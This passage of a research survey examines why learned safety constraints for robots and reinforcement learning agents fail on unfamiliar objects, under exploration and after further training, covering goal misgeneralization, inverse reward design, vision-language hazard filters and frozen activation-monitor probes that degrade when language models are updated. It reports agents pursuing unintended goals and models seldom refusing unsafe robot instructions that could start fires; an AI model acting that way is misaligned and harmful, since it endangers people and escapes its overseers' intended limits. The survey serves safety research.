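Unlike the battery pack, the porcelain bowl has features of its own, (0, 1), so a filter could treat it correctly. The filter does so only if ℓ has the right sign at (0, 1), and the training labels don't determine that sign.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

Two yes-or-no features have four possible combinations, and the robot's designers labeled only those of glass and cardboard. Four different rules therefore agree with every training example:

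| Rule | Glass (1, 1) | Cardboard (0, 0) | Porcelain bowl (0, 1) | Acrylic block (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent things break | breaks | safe | safe | breaks |
| Thin things break | breaks | safe | breaks | safe |
| Only things that are both transparent and thin break | breaks | safe | safe | safe |
| Anything transparent or thin breaks | breaks | safe | breaks | breaks |

Only the rule "thin things break" is correct for all four objects. A robot could learn any of these rules and score perfectly in training, but two of them would lead it to push the bowl.

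The general argument has four premises:

1. The training examples settle the labels of some feature values but not of others.
2. At least two rules that the classifier could learn agree with all the training labels.
3. Those rules disagree about a feature value that the robot meets later.
4. The learner has no other information about that value.

Suppose every opaque, thin object is porcelain in one home and plastic in another. The robot arrives at both with the same training, so it uses the same classifier, which must be wrong in one of them. As with contaminated fibers, picking a rule at random doesn't help.

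A single labeled porcelain bowl would eliminate the two of the four rules that allow the push, but no number of labels would help with the battery pack as long as the encoder keeps only these two features.

Better encoders make premise 2 easier to satisfy. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and if m of them have labels, 2^(2ⁿ − m) rules fit the labels. Two features and two labels give 4 rules. Adding the scale, which lets the robot tell the battery pack from cardboard, raises the number to 2⁶ = 64. Real classifiers can't represent every rule, but a feature that separates a new hazard from safe things also creates more unlabeled combinations.

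The missing information can also be about what people want. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a worktop that only ever held mugs and ingredients, and one morning a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, unimportant or welcome, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. Its designers could add vases to the training scenes, but the robot would have the same problem with the next unfamiliar object. Unlike the robot in the bowl example, which lacks a physical fact, this one could predict exactly how the vase will shatter and still not know whether to avoid breaking it.

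### Whether a good learner picks the right rule anyway

One objection is that premise 4 is false because the training method itself makes a neural network more likely to learn some of the rules that fit than others. These are often the simpler rules, and they are right often enough for machine learning to be useful on new inputs.

The preference is real, but it can depend on things unrelated to porcelain. For example, suppose the linear classifier ℓ(z) = c − w_a·a − w_b·b must score cardboard 1 and glass −1. A standard way to prefer simple rules is to pick the solution with the smallest weights (the lowest w_a² + w_b²). This gives c = 1 and w_a = w_b = 1, so the bowl scores 1 − 1 = 0, exactly on the boundary.

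Now suppose the encoder outputs thinness as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, which adds no information. The same method gives w_a = 0.4 and w_b = 0.8. The bowl scores 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, and the robot leaves it alone. If the encoder doubles the scale of transparency instead, the bowl scores +0.6 and the robot pushes it. So whether the robot pushes the bowl depends on the scale the encoder happens to use for each feature.

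In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured such preferences in 108 agents with different training histories. Each agent had learned to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and most had then learned to find a second object. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 runs per pair.

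The agents' choices were mostly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the more frequent choice between pairs they had held back. They were correct in 89.73% of cases. But "go to crosses" and "go to red things" both fit training on a red cross, and shape usually influenced the agents more than color did. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, since earlier researchers had found the same bias in image classifiers of that type. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and an agent that already valued one feature of its new goal learned to value the other feature much less.

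They also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. In its simplest form, training on a goal with features g gives an object with features f the value

v(f) = v(g) · (f · K g) / (g · K g)

where K is a matrix that describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and how much it confuses one with another. As an invented example, suppose shape counts four times as much as color, there is no confusion, and the red cross itself has the value 5. A blue cross then has the value 5 × 4/5 = 4 and a red ring 5 × 1/5 = 1. Of the runs in which the agent reaches either object, it goes to the cross first in about 95%. Nothing in training favored crosses over red things, so the preference comes entirely from K.

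The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents (the additional ones were trained with irrelevant objects in the maze). Parameters fitted to agents trained in one stage also gave good predictions for agents trained in two, so engineers might be able to find out in advance which features a network favors. The experiments covered one kind of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with one run per training history. Still, they are evidence that a learner can generalize predictably while following a rule its designers didn't intend.

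### CoinRun

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so getting the coin and getting to the wall earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the wall. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. It is also hard to detect, because the coin itself is familiar and only its location is new.

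Constraints have the same ambiguity. "Avoid transparent things" and "avoid fragile things" give the same answers for glass and cardboard, just as heading for the coin and heading for the wall produce the same behavior in training. A robot that misjudges the bowl also remains competent, and will push the bowl as smoothly as it pushes a box.

But an agent with the wrong goal of reaching the wall steers toward it in every level, whereas a robot with a faulty constraint does harm only when its task happens to require a push that the constraint should have stopped. If the candidate rules disagree, the filter can also take the cautious option of refusing the push, which loses only a little tidying time. An agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the wall has no equally neutral option unless it can stop and ask. Designers of constraints can therefore decide in advance whether they would rather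 block a safe push or allow a harmful one.

### Unseen patients

CoinRun involves no safety constraint. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well constraints carry over, using a simulator of diabetes patients in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. They tested eight algorithms that maximize a reward while keeping a cost, here the danger from high or low blood sugar, below a limit. They trained each agent on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others with the same diabetes type. The study covered three diabetes types and three age groups.

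The training targets were to keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and to keep a clinical risk score below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%, and their risk scores rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth had already failed in training, where it kept blood sugar in range 37% of the time.

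New patients are a milder test than new objects. Every patient has the same measured variables and faces the same harm, but patients differ in how strongly and quickly their bodies respond to insulin and food. The agents didn't have to work out that a glucose reading of 50 is dangerous, because clinicians had already written that rule and it holds for everyone. The porcelain bowl, by contrast, changes which features indicate danger, and the battery pack brings a danger that the labels didn't cover. The diabetes agents also fail partly because they can't observe a patient's sensitivity to insulin.

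Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety with a filter. A separate model estimates the patient's responses from recent readings and predicts blood sugar up to two hours ahead for each candidate action. The filter makes an action less likely if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for errors. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the filter raised time in range by 13.5 and 14.2 percentage points for the two algorithms that benefited most. The filter depends on past readings to show how a patient responds. The tidying robot could collect equivalent evidence about porcelain only by pushing some. Kwon and colleagues warn that even for patients, an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong.

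### Training on the cases that tell two rules apart

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization in CoinRun disappeared when the coin was somewhere else in just 2% of training levels. So a natural remedy is to find situations where the intended rule and alternative rules would lead to different behavior, and train on them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this works. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose such an agent loses one point in every distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, and 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing. Its average loss is then 0.001 points. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.01 points of the optimum may well produce this agent. In general, ordinary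 training can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

Their alternative minimizes the agent's worst-case regret, measured in lost reward. An adversary picks the levels on which the current agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. The agent in the example would have a regret of 1 because the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the best worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the optimum on any mix of the available levels. Even if such an agent had learned the wrong goal, it would lose very little reward on those levels.

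The tests used mazes where a simulated mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the adversarial methods worked when 1% did. The most advanced method, when given a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, worked in all three environments tested, even when only one level in 100,000 required different behavior for the intended goal than for the usual shortcut. But when it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

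Worst-case training could protect the porcelain bowl, but only under two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. Training must be able to produce the distinguishing situations, and the reward must be correct in them. An adversary that can only rearrange glasses and cardboard boxes will never produce anything opaque and thin. If the simulator contains bowls but its programmers forgot to make them breakable, nothing leads the adversary to select them, and the robot learns that pushing them is fine. Worst-case training is therefore most useful against situations that are rare in training but that somebody could have described.

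### Treating unseen terrain as uncertain

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer forgot something. In its example, an engineer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favors short routes and discourages driving on grass. Later the robot comes to lava, which the engineer never thought about. The reward for lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

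Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted on the terrain the engineer had in mind. The reward of a route is w·φ, where φ counts the cells of each terrain along the route and w holds the weight of each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote, and φ̃ the average counts when the robot follows them in the training world. The probability that the engineer's true weights are w is then

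P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's initial belief, β expresses how good the engineer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written instead.

The training world contains no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight of lava therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot's belief about it does not change, though the robot has learned something about grass and dirt. A designer would want this kind of uncertainty, because it is large only where the training world provided no evidence.

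To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws several candidate weights from its updated belief and chooses the route that scores best under the worst of them. Suppose the candidates for lava are −5, 0 and +3, and that a shortcut over one cell of lava saves four steps, each with a penalty of 1 point. A literal robot gives lava the weight 0 and takes the shortcut for a gain of 4. Under the worst candidate, the shortcut nets 4 − 5 = −1, so the cautious robot goes around.

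In grid-world tests, this planner avoided lava far more reliably than a literal one when a feature marked lava cells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed that feature and gave the robot 50 sensor readings per cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. They fitted the reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. The robot still avoided lava about as well when the reward used the raw readings directly, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it had to assign lava cells to a familiar one, which discarded much of the evidence that they were unusual.

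The tidying robot can plan with the same caution, using the four rules in the table as its candidates. Two of them predict that the bowl would break, so the robot leaves it alone. Two predict that the acrylic block would break, so the robot also leaves that alone, although pushing it would do no harm. All four predict that the battery pack is safe to push, since its features are (0, 0), so the robot pushes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the needless caution and note that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask the designer questions instead. They also point out that the candidates must include something close to the true reward, and no rule over the two features meets that requirement for the battery pack.

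### Constraints from models that know about porcelain

Every learner discussed so far was trained only on its own task. Premise 4 is much weaker for a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of pictures and texts, including many descriptions of porcelain breaking and damaged batteries burning. If such a model supplies the constraint, the robot no longer has to generalize from glass and cardboard.

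Systems differ in whether a person or a model identifies the hazard. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), the robot navigates with a reachability filter. When someone tells it to stay away from something, a vision-language model finds that thing in the camera image and marks its location as forbidden, and the robot recomputes the filter while it drives. This makes the constraint easy to change, but somebody still has to notice the danger. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to identify dangers instead. The model lists the unsafe spatial relations for each object in the scene and can also stop the arm from rotating its gripper or make it approach some objects more carefully.

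In *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers*, Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy let the model choose from a fixed list of constraints. Their system, VLTSafe, controls an arm that pulls a cereal box out from under another one on a crowded table. At the start of each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives an image and assigns each object one of four constraints: no contact, gentle contact, any contact, or no movement above it. A control policy trained in simulation then carries out the task within those limits. On a real table, GPT-4o marked mugs and electronic items as "no contact" and soft toys as "any contact". Given a choice of places to put the box, it chose the one with soft toys over the one with a porcelain mug. GPT-4o thus resolved a case very similar to the tidying robot's bowl without having trained on this task.

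In simulation with six objects, VLTSafe completed 95.5% of attempts safely when every object was fragile and 78.5% when the constraints varied at random. The simulation assigned the constraints, so these rates measure how well the arm follows them, not how well GPT-4o chooses them. Safe completion fell by 29% when the number of objects doubled to twelve. The model also processes the scene only once, so it can't react to anything that appears later.

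Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, removed both the person and the fixed list of constraints for each object. Their system, CORE, guides a mobile robot through places it has no map of, in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes constraints that combine an object it sees with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around or between. A wet-floor sign leads to "around the sign" as an unsafe region, and a row of traffic cones to "between the cones".
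2. A second model finds those objects in the image. The system projects the safe and unsafe pixels onto a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide, and a cell counts as safe if at least half of the points in it are safe.
3. A controller changes the robot's planned motion as little as possible while limiting its approach to unsafe cells. In the experiments, the maximum speed toward the boundary was 0.25 times the distance to it per second, so a robot one meter away could approach at 25 cm per second and had to slow down as it got closer.

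Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. Half of the 60 runs sent the robot toward a violation, and the other half were harmless.

| Filter | Success on unsafe tasks | Success on harmless tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| CORE with the correct constraints supplied by people | 96.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Language model that writes its rules before seeing the place | 16.6% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
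| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The third row matters most for the argument about underdetermination. The language model in that row also had general knowledge about hazards, but rules written in advance covered little beyond obvious warning signs. Applying the knowledge to the actual scene is what helped.

On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, and most failures came from locating hazards wrongly rather than from choosing the wrong constraint. In simulation, CORE's reasoning failures occurred when the model missed a hazard at a critical moment and recognized it too late. On a separate set of 100 images, the model correctly predicted 85% of unsafe regions and took 4.1 seconds per image. The model was Gemma 3 27B, a small open model that fits on a robot. Stronger models would probably miss fewer hazards but may take longer. CORE derives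 a guarantee that at least 90% of runs will be safe, using detection rates from those 100 images, which came from the same experimental setup. The 90% figure could be too high for a hazard that the model recognizes less often.

### How reliably models apply what they know

Benchmarks of *semantic safety* test whether a robot's model accounts for dangers that depend on what things are, not only where they are. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, says that the constraints in human surroundings are innumerable and mostly rare. The company's benchmark ASIMOV-2.0 therefore draws on records of real injuries. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that models performed differently on written descriptions than on images or video, and that they had trouble respecting the limits of a particular robot body.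 Smaller models and those with less time to reason usually did worse. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governance for robots, reports that every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and visual input.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but mostly at carrying out tasks. *Inspect Robots* (2026) put several of the strongest models of October 2026 in control of a pair of robot arms. On ordinary manipulation tasks, OpenAI's Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then gave six models, including Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. On three of the four, no model refused more than 5% of the time, although some of the tasks could have started a fire. Models this strong can surely explain what a burner does,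 so the knowledge probably had too little influence on what they did with the arms. The test measures refusal of a direct order, though, and a model asked to write constraints for a filter might do better.

*HazardArena* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of underdetermination in these systems. It uses pairs of scenes with the same layout and the same required movements, but what the objects mean makes one scene safe and the other hazardous. Further training on safe examples alone made robot models more skillful but did not teach them to hold back in the hazardous scene, so the training increased the danger. The four premises would lead one to expect this result. In safe scenes, "do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks unless it is dangerous" produce the same movements, so the training examples do not favor the second rule. The paper also evaluates two countermeasures: a vision-language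 model that checks actions, and additional training on examples of refusal. The refusal examples work like the labeled porcelain bowl, because they show a case where the two rules require different behavior.

The newest benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (2026), tests whether a model chooses the right kind of response at each moment, from continuing to calling for a person, and whether it identifies the actual risk and a suitable next action. It includes hazards that develop while the robot works, which a single check at the start would miss. The tests showed deficiencies across sixteen models.

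### What general knowledge leaves open

General knowledge settles the sign of ℓ for an ordinary porcelain bowl, but a constraint can need more than that. A vision-language model can supply the fact that crushed batteries burn, but the tidying robot also needs a limit on how hard it may push this pack. Even with perfect knowledge of batteries, a model could express only what each method's terms allow. VLTSafe's menu offers contact at limited speed but no limit on pressure against a wall, and CORE's four spatial terms can keep a robot away from the pack but can't describe a safe way to move it.

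Some of the missing information exists only in the household. The bowl on the floor may be an heirloom, or it may be cracked and about to be thrown away. The same is true of the coffee robot's vase, and the robot can't find out which by reading about vases.

Instructions can narrow this down, but they can also be ambiguous. Tabbara and colleagues told a block-stacking robot to grasp a cube of a certain color when the scene contained only cylinders in the colors they named. In 64% of runs, its filter still led it to grasp the blocks in the intended order, apparently based on color. They point out that whether it should have done so or refused to act depends on what the user meant. Similarly, a household instruction such as "don't push the glasses" leaves it unclear whether the robot may push a porcelain bowl.

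Premise 4 can also become true again for the vision-language model itself. A product released after the model was trained, or a familiar product with an unfamiliar chemistry, may resemble several things the model knows, some dangerous and some not. If a battery pack comes in a plain brown sleeve, the model might recognize the danger from a small printed symbol, or it might mistake the pack for packaging and assign it "any contact".

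## How exploring and continued learning weaken a fixed constraint

The tidying robot came across the bowl and the battery pack by accident. Other agents look for unfamiliar things or keep training after deployment, and either can make a constraint less reliable even though the constraint itself stays the same. Exploration takes the agent to states where the constraint was barely tested, and further training can change what the features mean.

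In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) call a system open-ended if it keeps producing outputs that are both novel and learnable. "Novel" means that an observer who stops learning today will always face some later output that is harder to predict, and "learnable" means that an observer who has followed the system for longer predicts its outputs better. They define the risk of a future output as the harm an observer would expect from it given what is known now. A safety certificate fails over time if one output stays within the accepted risk and a later one exceeds it, so safety has to be checked repeatedly. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement of the paper, *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, lists constraints that remain effective in novel situations among the research directions it proposes.

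This is a position paper without experiments, and its definitions don't imply that harm grows with novelty. For example, the acrylic block was new to the tidying robot but harmless. Whether a constraint gets worse depends on how the agent explores and what its training changes.

### Curiosity and untested states

Designers often give a reinforcement learning agent a bonus for novelty so that it doesn't settle for the first tolerable way of doing its task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form:

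r(s, a) = r_e(s, a) + η · r_i(s, a)

Here r_e is the task's own reward for taking action a in state s, r_i is the bonus, and η is a weight that designers can reduce over time. The bonus is meant to make the agent visit regions it has not seen more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a constraint errs on 0.1% of familiar states and 20% of new ones. If 1% of the states the agent visits are new, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. If a novelty bonus raises the share of new states to 40%, the rate becomes 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 8%. The same constraint now errs 27 times as often, but a test on familiar states would measure an error rate of 0.1% in both cases.

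The calculation assumes that new states remain unfamiliar to the agent. Normally the agent gets used to them and the exploration bonus fades, but some bonuses don't fade in noisy environments because randomness raises them just as ignorance does. Even when the bonus fades, the constraint improves only if someone labels what happened and retrains the constraint.

The bonus favors different dangers depending on how designers calculate it. If they measure novelty on the features, the agent earns a bonus for the porcelain bowl at (0, 1) but none for the battery pack at (0, 0). If they measure it on camera images, the agent earns a bonus for both. If the bonus is the world model's prediction error, the agent earns little for pushing the pack until the pack catches fire, and then earns a large bonus for the fire.

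An agent without curiosity can have a milder form of this problem. Among actions that look equally rewarding, a constrained agent tends to choose those whose cost it underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this with an extra cost term that draws on the agent's memory. On one set of simulated robots, the agent never exceeded its cost limit during training. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate was not an adequate substitute, since adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. However, memory can only help with hazards that resemble something the agent has already met.

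### What happens if exploration never stops

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a result about the long-run consequences of thorough exploration. At each step, their agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They call the agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. This requirement is modest in one way, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

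Cohen and colleagues add one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*. It holds that the agent's expected future reward doesn't approach the maximum, so the agent never reaches a state where rewards stay near-perfect forever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed at some point or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. They regard that loss as incapacitation for a capable agent in the real world.

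The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries a certain plan in it n times and then never again.
2. Another computable environment would have produced exactly the same experience so far, but would pay the maximum reward forever after one more try. In that environment, the agent misses out on the maximum forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often.
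3. If one of those plans causes destruction with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

A slightly weaker version of this result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The three best-known algorithms with either kind of optimality try everything even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

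The theorem also applies to an agent behind a safety filter, because the filter can count as part of the environment. A filter that blocks every route to a fire makes the fire inaccessible. But if battery packs keep arriving and the filter always treats them as cardboard, an agent of this kind will eventually crush one.

The result sets no deadline and concerns agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Practical robots explore far less. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1, and there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100,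 another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may miss large rewards, but it will also leave many dangerous things untried. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and their proposal leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. That assumption fails when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a household robot burns down a house.

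### Exploring within limits

Curiosity doesn't have to work as a reward. The driving agent in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to adjust how much danger it accepts:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) · (τ_max − τ_min)

C is the world model's latest prediction error, and ρ is that error rescaled using a running average of recent errors. With invented limits of 0.1 and 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold τ is 0.2. When predictions get worse, the threshold falls and intervention becomes more likely, which reverses the usual effect of curiosity. But C compares a prediction with what happened next, so it can make the robot more careful only after a first surprise, which is too late if that surprise is the fire.

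*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps curiosity as a reward but confines it to policies that can be shown to be safe. The agent learns a model of the dynamics with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and calculates each policy's expected cost under the worst model that still fits the data. It starts from a few policies known to be safe. It admits a new policy if a known safe policy's worst-case cost, plus a bound on how much more the new one could cost, stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a known policy has a worst-case cost of 6. A new policy that could add 3 is admitted, but one that could add 5 must wait until more data lower the known policy's worst-case cost. Among the admitted policies, the agent picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain, because it learns the most from that one.

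*ActSafe* proves that, with high probability, its agent stays within the cost limit throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. In simulated benchmarks with camera images, a practical version committed significantly fewer violations than other methods. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once. *ActSafe* fits that pattern because it delays the most novel behavior until the data support it.

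The proof assumes a safe starting set, smooth dynamics, calibrated uncertainty about those dynamics, and a cost function that is smooth and already known. The last assumption would fail for the tidying robot. *ActSafe* allows for uncertainty about how things move but not about what counts as harm, so a cost function that covers only breakage assigns no cost to the burning battery pack. *ActSafe* itself describes safe exploration without any assumptions as an ill-posed problem.

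### When the features change their meaning

Continued learning can break even a correct constraint. Suppose the designers have labeled a porcelain bowl and the robot has learned the correct rule, ℓ(z) = 1 − 2b, which is negative for thin objects and positive for thick ones. The robot then trains its encoder further to get better at tidying. Afterward, the encoder outputs the same two features in the opposite order, with thinness first.

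Nothing in this training discourages the swap, because the networks that plan the robot's movements train along with the encoder and adapt to its changes. But the constraint is frozen, so it still uses the second number as a measure of thinness.

| Object | Features before | Verdict before | Features after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | (1, 1) | refuse | (1, 1) | refuse |
| Cardboard box | (0, 0) | allow | (0, 0) | allow |
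| Porcelain bowl | (0, 1) | refuse | (1, 0) | allow |
| Acrylic block | (1, 0) | allow | (0, 1) | refuse |

The robot now pushes bowls and avoids acrylic blocks. The encoder has lost no information, and a test on the original glasses and boxes would show no problem. Real encoders rarely swap two features this neatly, but they can rotate, stretch and mix hundreds of them. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a paper on world models that learn continually, notes that learning a latent state doesn't guarantee a stable representation of the information useful across contexts.

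### How well classifiers survive further training

Most measurements come from language models, where engineers flag things such as harmful requests with *probes*, small classifiers on a network's internal features. A probe depends on those features just as ℓ depends on z.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four purposes on two language models, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways. Duan measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a case it should flag above one it shouldn't. Storing the model's weights at lower precision (quantization) lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had first been quantized. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended below 0.70, which Duan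 counts as unusable. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for private information but only 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe.

In a smaller set of cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. So the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared, as in the example of the swapped features. It can also move quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps.

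Other results are more favorable to frozen probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still work after a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, although that is a heavier intervention than ordinary fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that after post-training (the later training that turns a base model into an assistant), the base model's probes still worked on the words of the text under examination, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Whether a probe keeps working therefore depends on the kind of training, the property it detects and the place where engineers attach it, so it needs to be tested in each case.

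AUROC can also miss a failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the language model with an updated version. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Most of these failures made the probe too cautious, but the decrease made it more permissive than its operators had intended. In the first phase of the study, a check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the damaged probes, while one that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8%.

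In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms to test monitors that predict from a model's internal features whether the current attempt will fail. They fitted each monitor on ten runs of one task, then switched without notice to another task and to the version of the model fine-tuned for it. The frozen monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 on the first task to 0.536 after the switch, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

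Each switch changed both the task and the model's weights, so this experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the changed features. The monitor was also weak to begin with. In a separate simulation, the robot's model stayed fixed while the lighting, objects, camera or gripper changed. Refitting the monitor's last layer after every run raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five sets of tasks and made no clear difference on the fifth. Some of the frozen monitor's weakness therefore comes from changes in the robot's surroundings and equipment, which can occur even when the network stays the same.

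### Freezing, repairing or separating the constraint

The simplest way to prevent drift is to stop training the encoder, but this limits the agent's other abilities. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on one task after another and found that tying the features to their old values reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. Freezing the tidying robot's encoder would also make it permanently confuse battery packs with cardboard.

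If the encoder keeps learning, engineers can repair the constraint after each update. Shire and Kim used stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases of their first phase. Duan ran the same unlabeled inputs through both versions of the model and fitted a map from the new features back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a similar map restored performance in all nine cases, but a map limited to rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

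For the tidying robot, the map would swap the two features back and restore whatever the constraint did before, including its mistakes. Someone has to keep the old encoder, or its outputs, along with the raw images, and the threshold may still need adjusting. Shire and Kim found that, with one common type of map, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

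Full retraining can also correct old mistakes, but it needs labels. Images labeled before the update remain usable if the designers kept the images and not only their features. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of upkeep for a learner with a library of past behaviors. After every task, the learner updates its encoder and then re-encodes its stored libraries.

New labels can come from the robot's own experience. Jadhav and colleagues refitted the last layer of their monitor after each real run, using only whether the run had succeeded. AUROC after the switch averaged 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a complete reset at the switch. The refit needs little enough computation to run on a small onboard computer. But the method learns about failures by letting them happen, which is unacceptable when a failure means a burning battery pack rather than a dropped block.

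Repairs also invalidate earlier guarantees. Mootz and colleagues show that a conformal bound on accepted hazards holds only if the encoder and the classifier were fixed before calibration. After an update, the designers must calibrate again, and a 2% bound requires at least 49 hazardous examples that were not used in training. Those examples must also resemble the hazards the robot will meet, which is harder to ensure when the agent explores, because it seeks out situations unlike those in the log.

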